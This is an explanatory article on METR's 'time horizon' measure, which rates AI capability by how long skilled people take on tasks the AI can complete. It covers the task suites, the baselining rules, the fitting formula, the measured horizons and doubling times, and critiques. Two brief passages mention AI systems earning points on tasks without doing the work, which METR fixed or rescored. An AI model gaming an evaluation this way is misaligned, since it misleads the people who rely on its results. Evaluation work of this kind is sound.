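# Human task-completion time as a scale for AI capability

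## What it means to measure AI by human working time

Human working time is a unit for reporting how capable an AI system is. Instead of stating what share of test questions a system gets right, researchers state how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system can handle: five minutes, two hours, two days. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study METR's chart of the results closely, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

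Task length is the time a suitably skilled person needs to complete a task. METR mostly measures it by timing people it pays to do the task, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timing. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%.

One task in METR's collection gives a programmer data in one file format, with example files that show how the converted data should look. The programmer has to work out the conversion rules from the examples and then write a short program that applies them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the length of this task at 56 minutes.

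If an AI system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed on about half of the two-hour tasks in the collection, more than half of those about as long as the conversion task, and fewer than half of the eight-hour ones, such as rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster. These expectations apply to tasks of a given length as a group, so the system may still solve the conversion task every time, or never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at roughly a third of these tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

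The two hours are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the AI runs. AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) therefore describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI systems can replace at a 50% success rate.

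A two-hour horizon also does not show whether the system can do other kinds of two-hour work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The people who set the task lengths do not know the project behind each task, so METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour Hollywood film and discussing the plot sensibly, which the chart gives no evidence that a system can do. Even within software, a manager cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

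### Why benchmark percentages were not enough

For years AI companies reported progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Once systems get nearly everything right, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that this leaves no long-term trend line to draw. High scores could also mislead. By 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension benchmark, but they were still useless for most tasks.

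Kwa and colleagues also objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial tasks with little economic value. They added that some benchmarks, including HellaSwag (2019) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025), use questions chosen because the best models at the time failed them, which skews any comparison with people. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a paper on converting benchmark results into human time, note that even a rising score is hard to interpret. The gain may come entirely from short, routine items while longer ones remain as hard as before, and an equal gain on another benchmark may reflect a very different change in practical ability.

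Human working time seemed to offer a way to compare tasks from different tests. Anything a person can do takes some amount of time, so a trivial question and a week-long project can be placed on the same scale.

### From Ngo's proposal to METR's paper

Kwa and colleagues trace the idea to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In 2023 Ngo argued for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly able as a person, as a continuous scale rather than a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. His term "t-AGI" means a system that does better than most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has a time limit of t. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing a large piece of software. The time limit applied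 to the people. Ngo set aside how much computing the AI used, reasoning that the usual obstacle is being able to do a task at all.

Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had explored a related idea in 2020, connecting the computing power needed to train an AI model with the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would have to perform to transform society. METR's contribution was to run the tests. Its paper first appeared in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and a later version added the word "Software" to the title.

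METR's measure is much less demanding than Ngo's definition. A one-month AGI must outperform most experts across most kinds of intellectual work, whereas a system with a one-month horizon only has to meet a set standard half the time on month-long tasks of the kind METR collects. Kwa and colleagues therefore caution that their forecasts are for a one-month horizon on software tasks, not for one-month AGI.

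### The tasks

METR wanted to compare AI systems with very different abilities. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, could write complex programs. No existing benchmark included both tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and tasks hard enough for Claude, so METR combined three sets of tasks, for a total of 170.

The easiest set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds. One task is to pick, from four file names including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", the file most likely to contain a password. METR created SWAA because its shortest existing tasks took about a minute, which was too long to measure the abilities of the oldest models. METR wrote all the questions before seeing any model attempt them, to avoid favouring one model over another.

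Another 97 tasks came from Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST), whose tasks take people from one minute to thirty hours. Each has written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result. One of the easy tasks is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one near the upper end of the range, which is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies, matches them by approximate rules and avoids duplicates. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and in METR's data the human time is 23 hours 37 minutes.

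The remaining seven tasks, from a set called RE-Bench, are open-ended problems in machine-learning research. In one, the participant receives a script that trains an existing language model further on new data, and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. Because such problems have no natural finishing point, METR set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. It counted an AI system's attempt as a success if the score matched the average for people who had worked seven to nine hours.

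Comparing models by percentage is difficult because the gap between them depends on the task set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, were close on SWAA (practically all tasks versus 98%) and RE-Bench (4% versus 0%), but far apart on HCAST (58% versus 23%). Because every task had a human completion time, METR could pool the results, fit a curve to each model's successes and failures, and use it to estimate a single horizon for that model.

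The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this procedure needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it passes. As models improved, METR began to run short of tasks they failed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could earn the points without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Horizons measured on the original and enlarged collections are therefore not quite the same quantity.

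METR (2026) called the enlarged collection of tasks nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and in May it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Although human time has no upper limit as a unit, any collection of tasks has one. In November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added tasks with far longer estimated human times and some with more open-ended goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored for usefulness.

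### Four claims in one phrase

Lee's summary of METR's chart runs from GPT-3.5, at tasks of about 30 seconds, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Anyone who reads such a list as a common scale of ability is accepting several claims together:

- Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems.
- Horizons rank AI systems, so that the system with the longer horizon is the more capable one.
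- Horizons from different domains are comparable, so that two hours in software means the same as two hours in law or mathematics.
- People and AI systems can share the scale, so that one can set a system's horizon beside a person's.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, even if longer tasks are harder for every AI system, the ranking of systems can depend on the success rate used to compare them. Suppose system A is nearly perfect on tasks of up to an hour, then deteriorates quickly and reaches 50% at two hours. System B fails a quarter of five-minute tasks but solves half of four-hour tasks. B has the longer horizon at a 50% success rate, and A has the longer horizon at 80%.

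A ranking of AI systems can be correct even if human time is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for them. If a new system solves everything an old one solves and more, it will normally have the longer horizon, even if some long tasks are easy for both systems and both fail some short ones. Liu and colleagues rank systems without using human time. Their method infers each task's difficulty from which systems succeed at it, then uses known human times to convert the resulting scale into minutes and hours.

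Task length can be a useful scale within each domain even if a system's horizon differs between domains. A system might have a horizon of two hours in software and two minutes in reading charts, while success falls steadily with task length in both and the same systems lead in both. The system's horizon would then have to be stated separately for each domain. Even if the horizons were the same in every domain, that would not establish where people fall on the scale.

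METR uses people's times to label the tasks, not to score the people. To give a person a horizon, a researcher would have to test them as METR tests an AI system, by setting them the tasks, counting successes and failures, and finding the task length at which the success rate drops to half. Someone given eight hours for each task would not necessarily have an eight-hour horizon. A shared scale for people and AI systems might work in only one domain, just as chess ratings can cover both people and programs but measure only chess. It might also fail if people and AI systems struggled with different tasks, even if the scale worked well for comparing AI systems with each other.

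## Whose working time sets the length of a task

Most of METR's task lengths come from timing people it pays to do the tasks, whom it calls baseliners. It uses the same lengths for every AI system it tests. If the baseliners had taken twice as long on every task, every system's horizon would have doubled without any system solving more tasks.

### From timed attempts to a task length

METR's baseliners are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that the baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. According to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind HCAST, METR's largest set of tasks, recruited 140 people, mainly through METR employees' professional networks. These recruits made 563 attempts, or about four each.

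Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Each baseliner who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to complete it received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. On a task with an average of four hours, someone earning $60 an hour would get a $120 bonus for completing it and another $240 for being the fastest.

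METR turns the attempts into a length as follows:

1. It gives each baseliner generally the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.
2. A program scores the result. For an HCAST task, the attempt is a success if it reaches a target score, and AI systems have to reach the same score.
3. Other baseliners repeat the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number at about four attempts per task.
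4. METR discards the times of the failed attempts.
5. It takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is the task's length.

The fourth step, which drops failed attempts, removes a lot of data. In METR's original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 did. In its note on the method's limits, METR says it ignores failures because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

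This is a fair reason not to treat a failure as a completion time, but a failed attempt still gives some information. If someone works for three hours without finishing, the task takes them more than three hours, whatever made them stop. Slow attempts also have more time to go wrong or be abandoned, so discarding failures tends to remove slow people. METR accepts in its note that using failures as minimum times would make the measured lengths longer.

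The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. In a geometric mean, a person who takes half the typical time and a person who takes double cancel out, whereas the slow person would count for more in an ordinary average. This matters because completion times vary greatly between people. METR's success curve uses the logarithm of task length, so every doubling is the same size step, and taking the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging on that scale.

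### One task under different rules

Suppose four baseliners attempt a task. Three succeed, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The fourth gives up after 180 minutes. METR would drop the fourth attempt and calculate the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes. Other defensible rules give other lengths:

| Rule | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Fastest success | 30 minutes |
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 60 minutes |
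| Ordinary average of the successes | 70 minutes |
| Geometric mean of all four, as if the fourth person had finished at 180 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Survival analysis, with the fourth person needing more than 180 minutes | about 90 minutes |

Survival analysis is a method from medical statistics for studies that end before everyone has experienced the event of interest, which here is finishing the task. The last row gives the median time that best fits three finishers and one person who had not finished after three hours, assuming that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve.

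An AI system that solves this task half the time would look 50% more capable under the last rule than under METR's. The choice between the two kinds of average matters less on METR's real data, where the ordinary average is about 25% above the geometric mean, according to METR's note. METR also says there that reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It considers it most important to keep to one convention, which protects comparisons between systems but doesn't settle what a two-hour horizon means to someone who would have chosen a different rule.

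### Skilled professionals or average workers

The baseliners are more skilled than the average worker, but according to METR's note, top engineers, such as employees of the leading AI laboratories, would finish the tasks sooner. If these engineers worked twice as fast on every task, a system with a two-hour horizon on METR's scale would have a one-hour horizon measured by their times.

Task lengths cannot be based on the average member of the public. Most people could not speed up a trading program by rewriting it for a graphics chip, however long they had, so that task would have no length. The average has to be taken within an occupation, and the choice of occupation can change the order of the tasks as well as their lengths. A security specialist might need 20 minutes for a break-in exercise and three hours for a web page, while a web developer might need three hours for the exercise and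 20 minutes for the page.

METR limits this problem by choosing baseliners who know the relevant field. Even so, about half of their attempts at the longer tasks failed. The length of a task is therefore the time that successful professionals needed, and a professional picked at random might take longer or fail.

### New hires or established employees

Baseliners are new to the project behind each task, so they are unfamiliar with its code, earlier conversations and the team's unwritten habits. METR therefore says its task lengths probably overstate how long experts would take to do equivalent work in their own jobs.

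Kwa and colleagues measured this gap on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix the same issues. At those ratios, a repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes would take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours.

They also gave the issues to AI systems. The systems did about as well as their horizons predicted when the contractors' times set the task lengths, but worse than predicted when the maintainers' times did. This supports METR's reading of a horizon as the work of a new hire or freelancer. The result is much less impressive to an employer comparing a system with existing staff, because at these ratios, work that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. The experiment was small and came from a single organisation, so the ratios of 5 and 18 may not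 hold elsewhere.

The ratio will probably also change as tasks get longer. Suppose a newcomer needs two eight-hour days to learn a codebase and then works as fast as a maintainer. A fix that takes the maintainer one hour takes the newcomer 17 hours, and a project that takes the maintainer 20 days takes the newcomer 22. If an AI system advanced from the first task to the second, its horizon would double a little over three times on the newcomer's scale and more than seven times on the maintainer's. In this example, the choice between newcomer and maintainer affects the measured speed of progress as well as the level.

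Kwa and colleagues count a horizon of one month as 167 working hours. They note that new employees typically start to become productive after about a month, so a system able to do month-long tasks might be able to acquire context the way an employee does. If so, it could take on work that depends on knowing the organisation.

### With or without AI help

A baseliner who can ask an AI system for help will usually finish sooner, which shortens the task's measured length and lowers the horizons of the tested systems. METR has not applied the same rule about AI help to every task. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different benchmark, notes that METR allowed baseliners to use language models on the RE-Bench tasks.

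Any fixed rule about AI help would do for comparing systems with each other, but a scale meant to show progress over several years has to use people without AI help, or with help from one fixed date, because the help improves. If a programmer in 2024 needed four hours for a task and a programmer with better AI tools needs one hour in 2026, the task has become a one-hour task. The horizon of an AI system that can do it then falls by three hours, even though the system is no worse. Once a tool can do the whole task, a person's time shrinks to writing the request and checking the answer.

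People willing to work without AI are becoming harder to find. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at METR that began in August 2025 and compared software developers' speed with and without AI tools. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which the researchers believe changed who signed up. The recorded time per task was also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

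That experiment measured productivity rather than task lengths, but anyone timing people in 2026 faces the same obstacles. If the developers who refuse to work without AI are the ones who gain most from it, the people left in the sample are not typical. Researchers also cannot just time people with AI help and apply a standard correction. METR's previous experiment, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

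### Measured or guessed

METR used researchers' estimates of completion time for 21 tasks in its original collection, about one in eight. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths in the enlarged suite are experts' estimates. For these tasks, METR either could not obtain timings or judged them invalid, for example because too few people succeeded.

Guesses are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest systems. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its original suite, but only 5 of the 31 in the enlarged suite. It also changed the human times of 26 existing tasks when it enlarged the suite, so a task's length can change after publication.

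Cost explains much of this. Four attempts at a 16-hour task take 64 hours and cost $3,200 to $6,400 at METR's hourly rates, before any bonus, and some of the attempts will probably fail.

Experts' estimates of task length can be wrong in a way that distorts the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a likely case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in large open-source programs. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Compared with the times of METR's contractors, these estimates were too low mainly for the easiest fixes. Older AI systems succeed mostly on easy tasks, so the low estimates made their horizons too short and made later progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these errors may explain why the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, against 143 days for 2024 models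 on METR's own tasks.

Defenders of METR's trend point out that other benchmarks show similar growth. Witkin replies in Transformer, which published his article, that many of those benchmarks use annotators' guesses of task length instead of timings, so they share sources of error with METR's results and with each other. The SWE-bench case partly supports him. Growth there was also exponential, but its speed differed by a factor of two.

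#### Lengths estimated by language models

Some researchers now ask language models to guess how long tasks take people. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In one problem, the solver has to train a program to recognise the shape in each set of 512 points on a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise.

The benchmark's creator could not afford to pay people to solve the 17 problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* therefore uses predictions from four language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Each predicted how long the median AI researcher, working without AI help, would need to reach five scores on each problem, from 25% to 95%. The models received a description of the problem, the conditions under which the imagined researcher would work, and examples of code that had achieved various scores.

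The predictions for the same problem sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. When pooled, they gave a horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus. The creator had also guessed the human times for three problems before looking at the models' answers. Those guesses were lower by a factor of three for the easiest score and eight for the hardest.

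When the creator adjusted all the predictions to match these guesses, the horizons fell by a factor of three to eight, but the doubling time changed only from 4.8 months to 5.7. The adjusted horizons were close to METR's, which the creator regards as probably a coincidence. The study can't show which set of horizons is more accurate, because it had no measured human times, only one person's guesses for three problems.

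METR has used a language model in a similar way. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. To estimate the human work behind the contest's improvements, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for an estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agreement is encouraging, but the contributors estimated from memory, and METR calls the figure very uncertain.

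The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Someone who estimates the length of a task from its finished solution can easily leave that time out. METR's timings include time spent on dead ends, but only in attempts that eventually succeeded.

### A small sample from one network

Witkin thinks that the lengths are unreliable even where METR did time people. With 286 successful attempts and 97 HCAST tasks, he calculates about three successes per task, many of them by the same people. One cannot, he argues, generalise from three members of one professional network to software engineers as a whole. He also criticises the hourly pay, because baseliners earned more if they took longer. (He objects to the realism of the tasks too, but that would remain a problem with a perfect sample of people.)

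The bonuses weaken the argument that hourly pay rewards slow work, but they don't refute it. In the earlier example of a four-hour task at $60 an hour, a baseliner who finishes first in three hours earns $540, and someone who finishes in six hours earns $480. But a person who takes three hours and comes second earns only $300. Whether that person has a reason to work slowly depends on what they can do with the three hours they saved. If METR has another task for them, they lose nothing by working quickly.

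The two faults that Witkin identifies would also bias METR's horizon estimates in opposite directions. If METR's contacts are unusually able, the task lengths are too short for typical engineers, and METR understates the horizons relative to those engineers. If hourly pay slows people down, the lengths are too long and METR overstates the horizons. Witkin does not measure either effect.

In a note on the method's limits, METR responds to critics in general, without naming Witkin. It concedes that each timed task has few baselines, and defends the trend rather than the individual figures. Kwa and colleagues had tested the effect of small samples by multiplying every task length by a random factor, drawn from the actual variation between baseliners, and repeating this 10,000 times. METR reports that this had minimal impact on the results. An overestimate on one task tends to cancel an underestimate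 on another.

Random factors can't reveal an error that all the tasks share, such as a bias in recruitment. For such errors, METR relies on the wide range of its task lengths, a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If every length is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The error might instead grow with length, so that the shortest tasks are labelled correctly and the longest take twice as long as METR believes. The true range would then be 14 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time would change by only about 7%.

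This argument is weaker for recent progress, as Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out. Over a few months the horizon moves through only a small part of the range of task lengths, and most lengths at the long end are guesses. METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, are 60 and 320 minutes, a gap of about 2.4 doublings. If errors in the lengths of the long tasks had made the second figure double its true value, the real gap would be 1.4 doublings, and progress between the two systems would have been little more than half as fast.

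*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, quantified several of these errors. METR's own calculation treats each task length as exact. The reanalysis included the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failures and the guessed lengths when it estimated horizons and doubling times. An AI system wrote nearly all of its code.

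Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a two-hour horizon into roughly two and a half to three hours. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

An error shared by all the task lengths had a much larger effect. ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if METR's lengths were all too long or all too short by as much as baseliners typically differ in speed. Horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a two-hour horizon anywhere from 52 minutes to about 4 hours 36 minutes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

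These results support METR's defence of the trend and much of Witkin's complaint about the levels. The choice of baseliners heavily affects an estimate that a particular system has a two-hour horizon, but it only slightly affects an estimate that horizons double every few months, provided that the same kind of people attempted the short tasks and the long ones.

ErnestScribbler could not test that condition and has asked METR for the data needed to do so. If stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than if the baseliners who did the easy ones had attempted them. Recent systems' horizons depend on the harder tasks, so they would be too short compared with those of older systems, and real progress would be faster than METR's chart shows. This could happen even if METR did not assign its best people to the hardest tasks, because the people who succeed on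 a task that most fail are probably stronger than average, and METR keeps only their times.

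## How a time horizon is calculated and what the measurements show

Once every task has a length, METR can fit a success curve to an AI system's results and read the system's horizon off it.

### The formula

METR's model of success can be written as:

log-odds of success = slope × (log2 of the horizon − log2 of the task length)

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it.

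Log2 rises by one each time a number doubles, for example from 60 to 120, so the part of the formula in brackets is how many times the task's length must double to reach the horizon. The slope is the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles. METR estimates the horizon and the slope separately for each AI system.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds are e^1.2, or about 3.32, and the chance of success is 3.32 ÷ 4.32, or about 77%. On a 120-minute task, the log-odds are zero and the chance is 50%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%. With the same horizon and a slope of 1.2, the system would succeed on 92% of 30-minute tasks and 8% of eight-hour tasks.

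METR's formula uses natural logarithms instead of log2, so its slope parameter, β, is larger. A slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to a β of about 0.87. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes in this example.

### Fitting the curve

An AI system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each task several times. The data it analysed in March 2026 typically had eight runs per task, while its results page lists six. Before the main test, METR uses a small separate set of tasks to choose and adjust the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. Afterwards, reviewers check runs in which the system may have earned points without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

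The testing software can affect the result. METR originally used its own program, Vivaria, then moved to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. On the enlarged suite, METR ran three systems with both programs and found very little difference.

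METR then uses maximum likelihood to choose the horizon and slope that make the recorded results most probable. If a system passed a 30-minute task in six out of eight runs, a curve that predicts a 77% chance of success on that task fits much better than one that predicts 99%, because two failures would be very unlikely at 99%.

The roughly 230 tasks in the enlarged suite belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. A system that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so 16 related tasks provide less information than 16 unrelated ones. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. Each task in a family of 16 counts as a quarter of a task, and the whole family counts as four. Removing this weighting changes the horizons by less than 10%.

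### Confidence intervals

METR uses bootstrapping to estimate how uncertain a horizon is. It draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families come up more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family in the same way, then runs within each task, and fits a new curve to the resampled data. METR repeats this many times and takes the confidence interval from the resulting range of horizons.

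The interval shows roughly how much a system's horizon might have differed if METR had collected different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the task lengths or the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. Because all the systems attempt largely the same tasks, an unusually easy collection would raise all their horizons. Two systems can therefore have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better on the tasks tested.

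### Measured horizons

These are METR's 50% horizons for selected systems on the enlarged suite, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1):

| System | Date | Horizon | Confidence interval | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | Before |
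| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added to METR's chart May 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable | After |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting method that had affected its measurements of every system. The correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%, so the first three rows of the table are not directly comparable with the last two. In the table, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.2 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the true factor would be 2.8.

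Horizons measured on the original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), also differ from those measured on the enlarged suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from about two and a quarter hours on the original suite to over three and a half hours on the enlarged one. The horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

### Doubling times

METR calculates the doubling time from systems that had the longest horizon when they came out. It plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples, against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

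For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, METR also tried a linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Both fitted much worse than steady doubling. METR does not use an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Until a slowdown appears, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

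In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods:

| Systems included | Original suite (TH1) | Enlarged suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 197 days, using TH1 results for systems before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the 196-day doubling time as seven months. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but four months is closer to the figure from the enlarged task suite for systems since 2023.

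The two suites give different doubling times for largely the same AI systems over the same period. The enlarged suite lowered the horizons of older systems and raised those of newer ones, so the measured growth was faster. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the enlarged one.

All of these doubling times predate the March correction, which would make them slightly longer. The effect is small over several years, since even a 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would remove only a third of a doubling from the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4.

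The evidence for faster growth since 2024 was limited at first. METR's original report suggested that the horizon might be doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong. The post treats the January update as confirmation of the faster rate. It estimates that the horizon grows about tenfold each year at this rate, compared with about 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

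### The 14 tasks behind the 2025 trend

During 2025, the longest horizon on the original suite rose from 56 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of that growth was between one and four hours, a range in which the suite had only 14 tasks. The researcher Shashwat Goel objected that so few tasks could not support such an influential trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* shortens his point to say that the test "only covers 14 samples", which could suggest that the whole suite had 14 tasks rather than 170.

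If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon, a system that solved eight of them instead of seven would have a success rate of 57% instead of 50%. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon would be about 40% longer. An AI company could therefore lengthen its system's measured horizon considerably by training it on similar problems, without making it better at other work.

One reply is that METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, so results on ten-minute and ten-hour tasks also help to place it. This makes the horizon less sensitive to any single task, but only if METR has chosen the right shape of curve. If the true relationship between task length and success has a different shape, results on ten-minute tasks can make the estimate at three hours worse.

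METR's confidence intervals already account for the small number of tasks. On the original suite, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. METR said the upper limit was probably noise from limited data. Quoting the estimate without the interval overstates its precision.

The enlarged suite provided a partial test of Goel's objection. It raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%, so GPT-5's horizon went from less than half of Opus 4.5's to two-thirds of it. The trend since 2024 became steeper. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the gap between two neighbouring systems than to the claim that horizons grew rapidly over two years. But the two suites share many tasks, so this was not an independent check.

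### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

TH1.1 has few tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which it would stop succeeding. Lee argues that this makes it impossible to tell whether the jump to 12 hours was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

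When there are few results beyond the horizon, METR has to extend the curve from results on shorter tasks, so small changes in the slope have large effects on the horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is about 7 hours 25 minutes if the slope is 0.6, and about 11 hours if the slope is 0.5.

#### The regularisation error

In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had lengthened the time horizons of the strongest systems. Its fitting program included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a common way to stop a model from following random variation too closely, but METR had not intended this one to influence the results.

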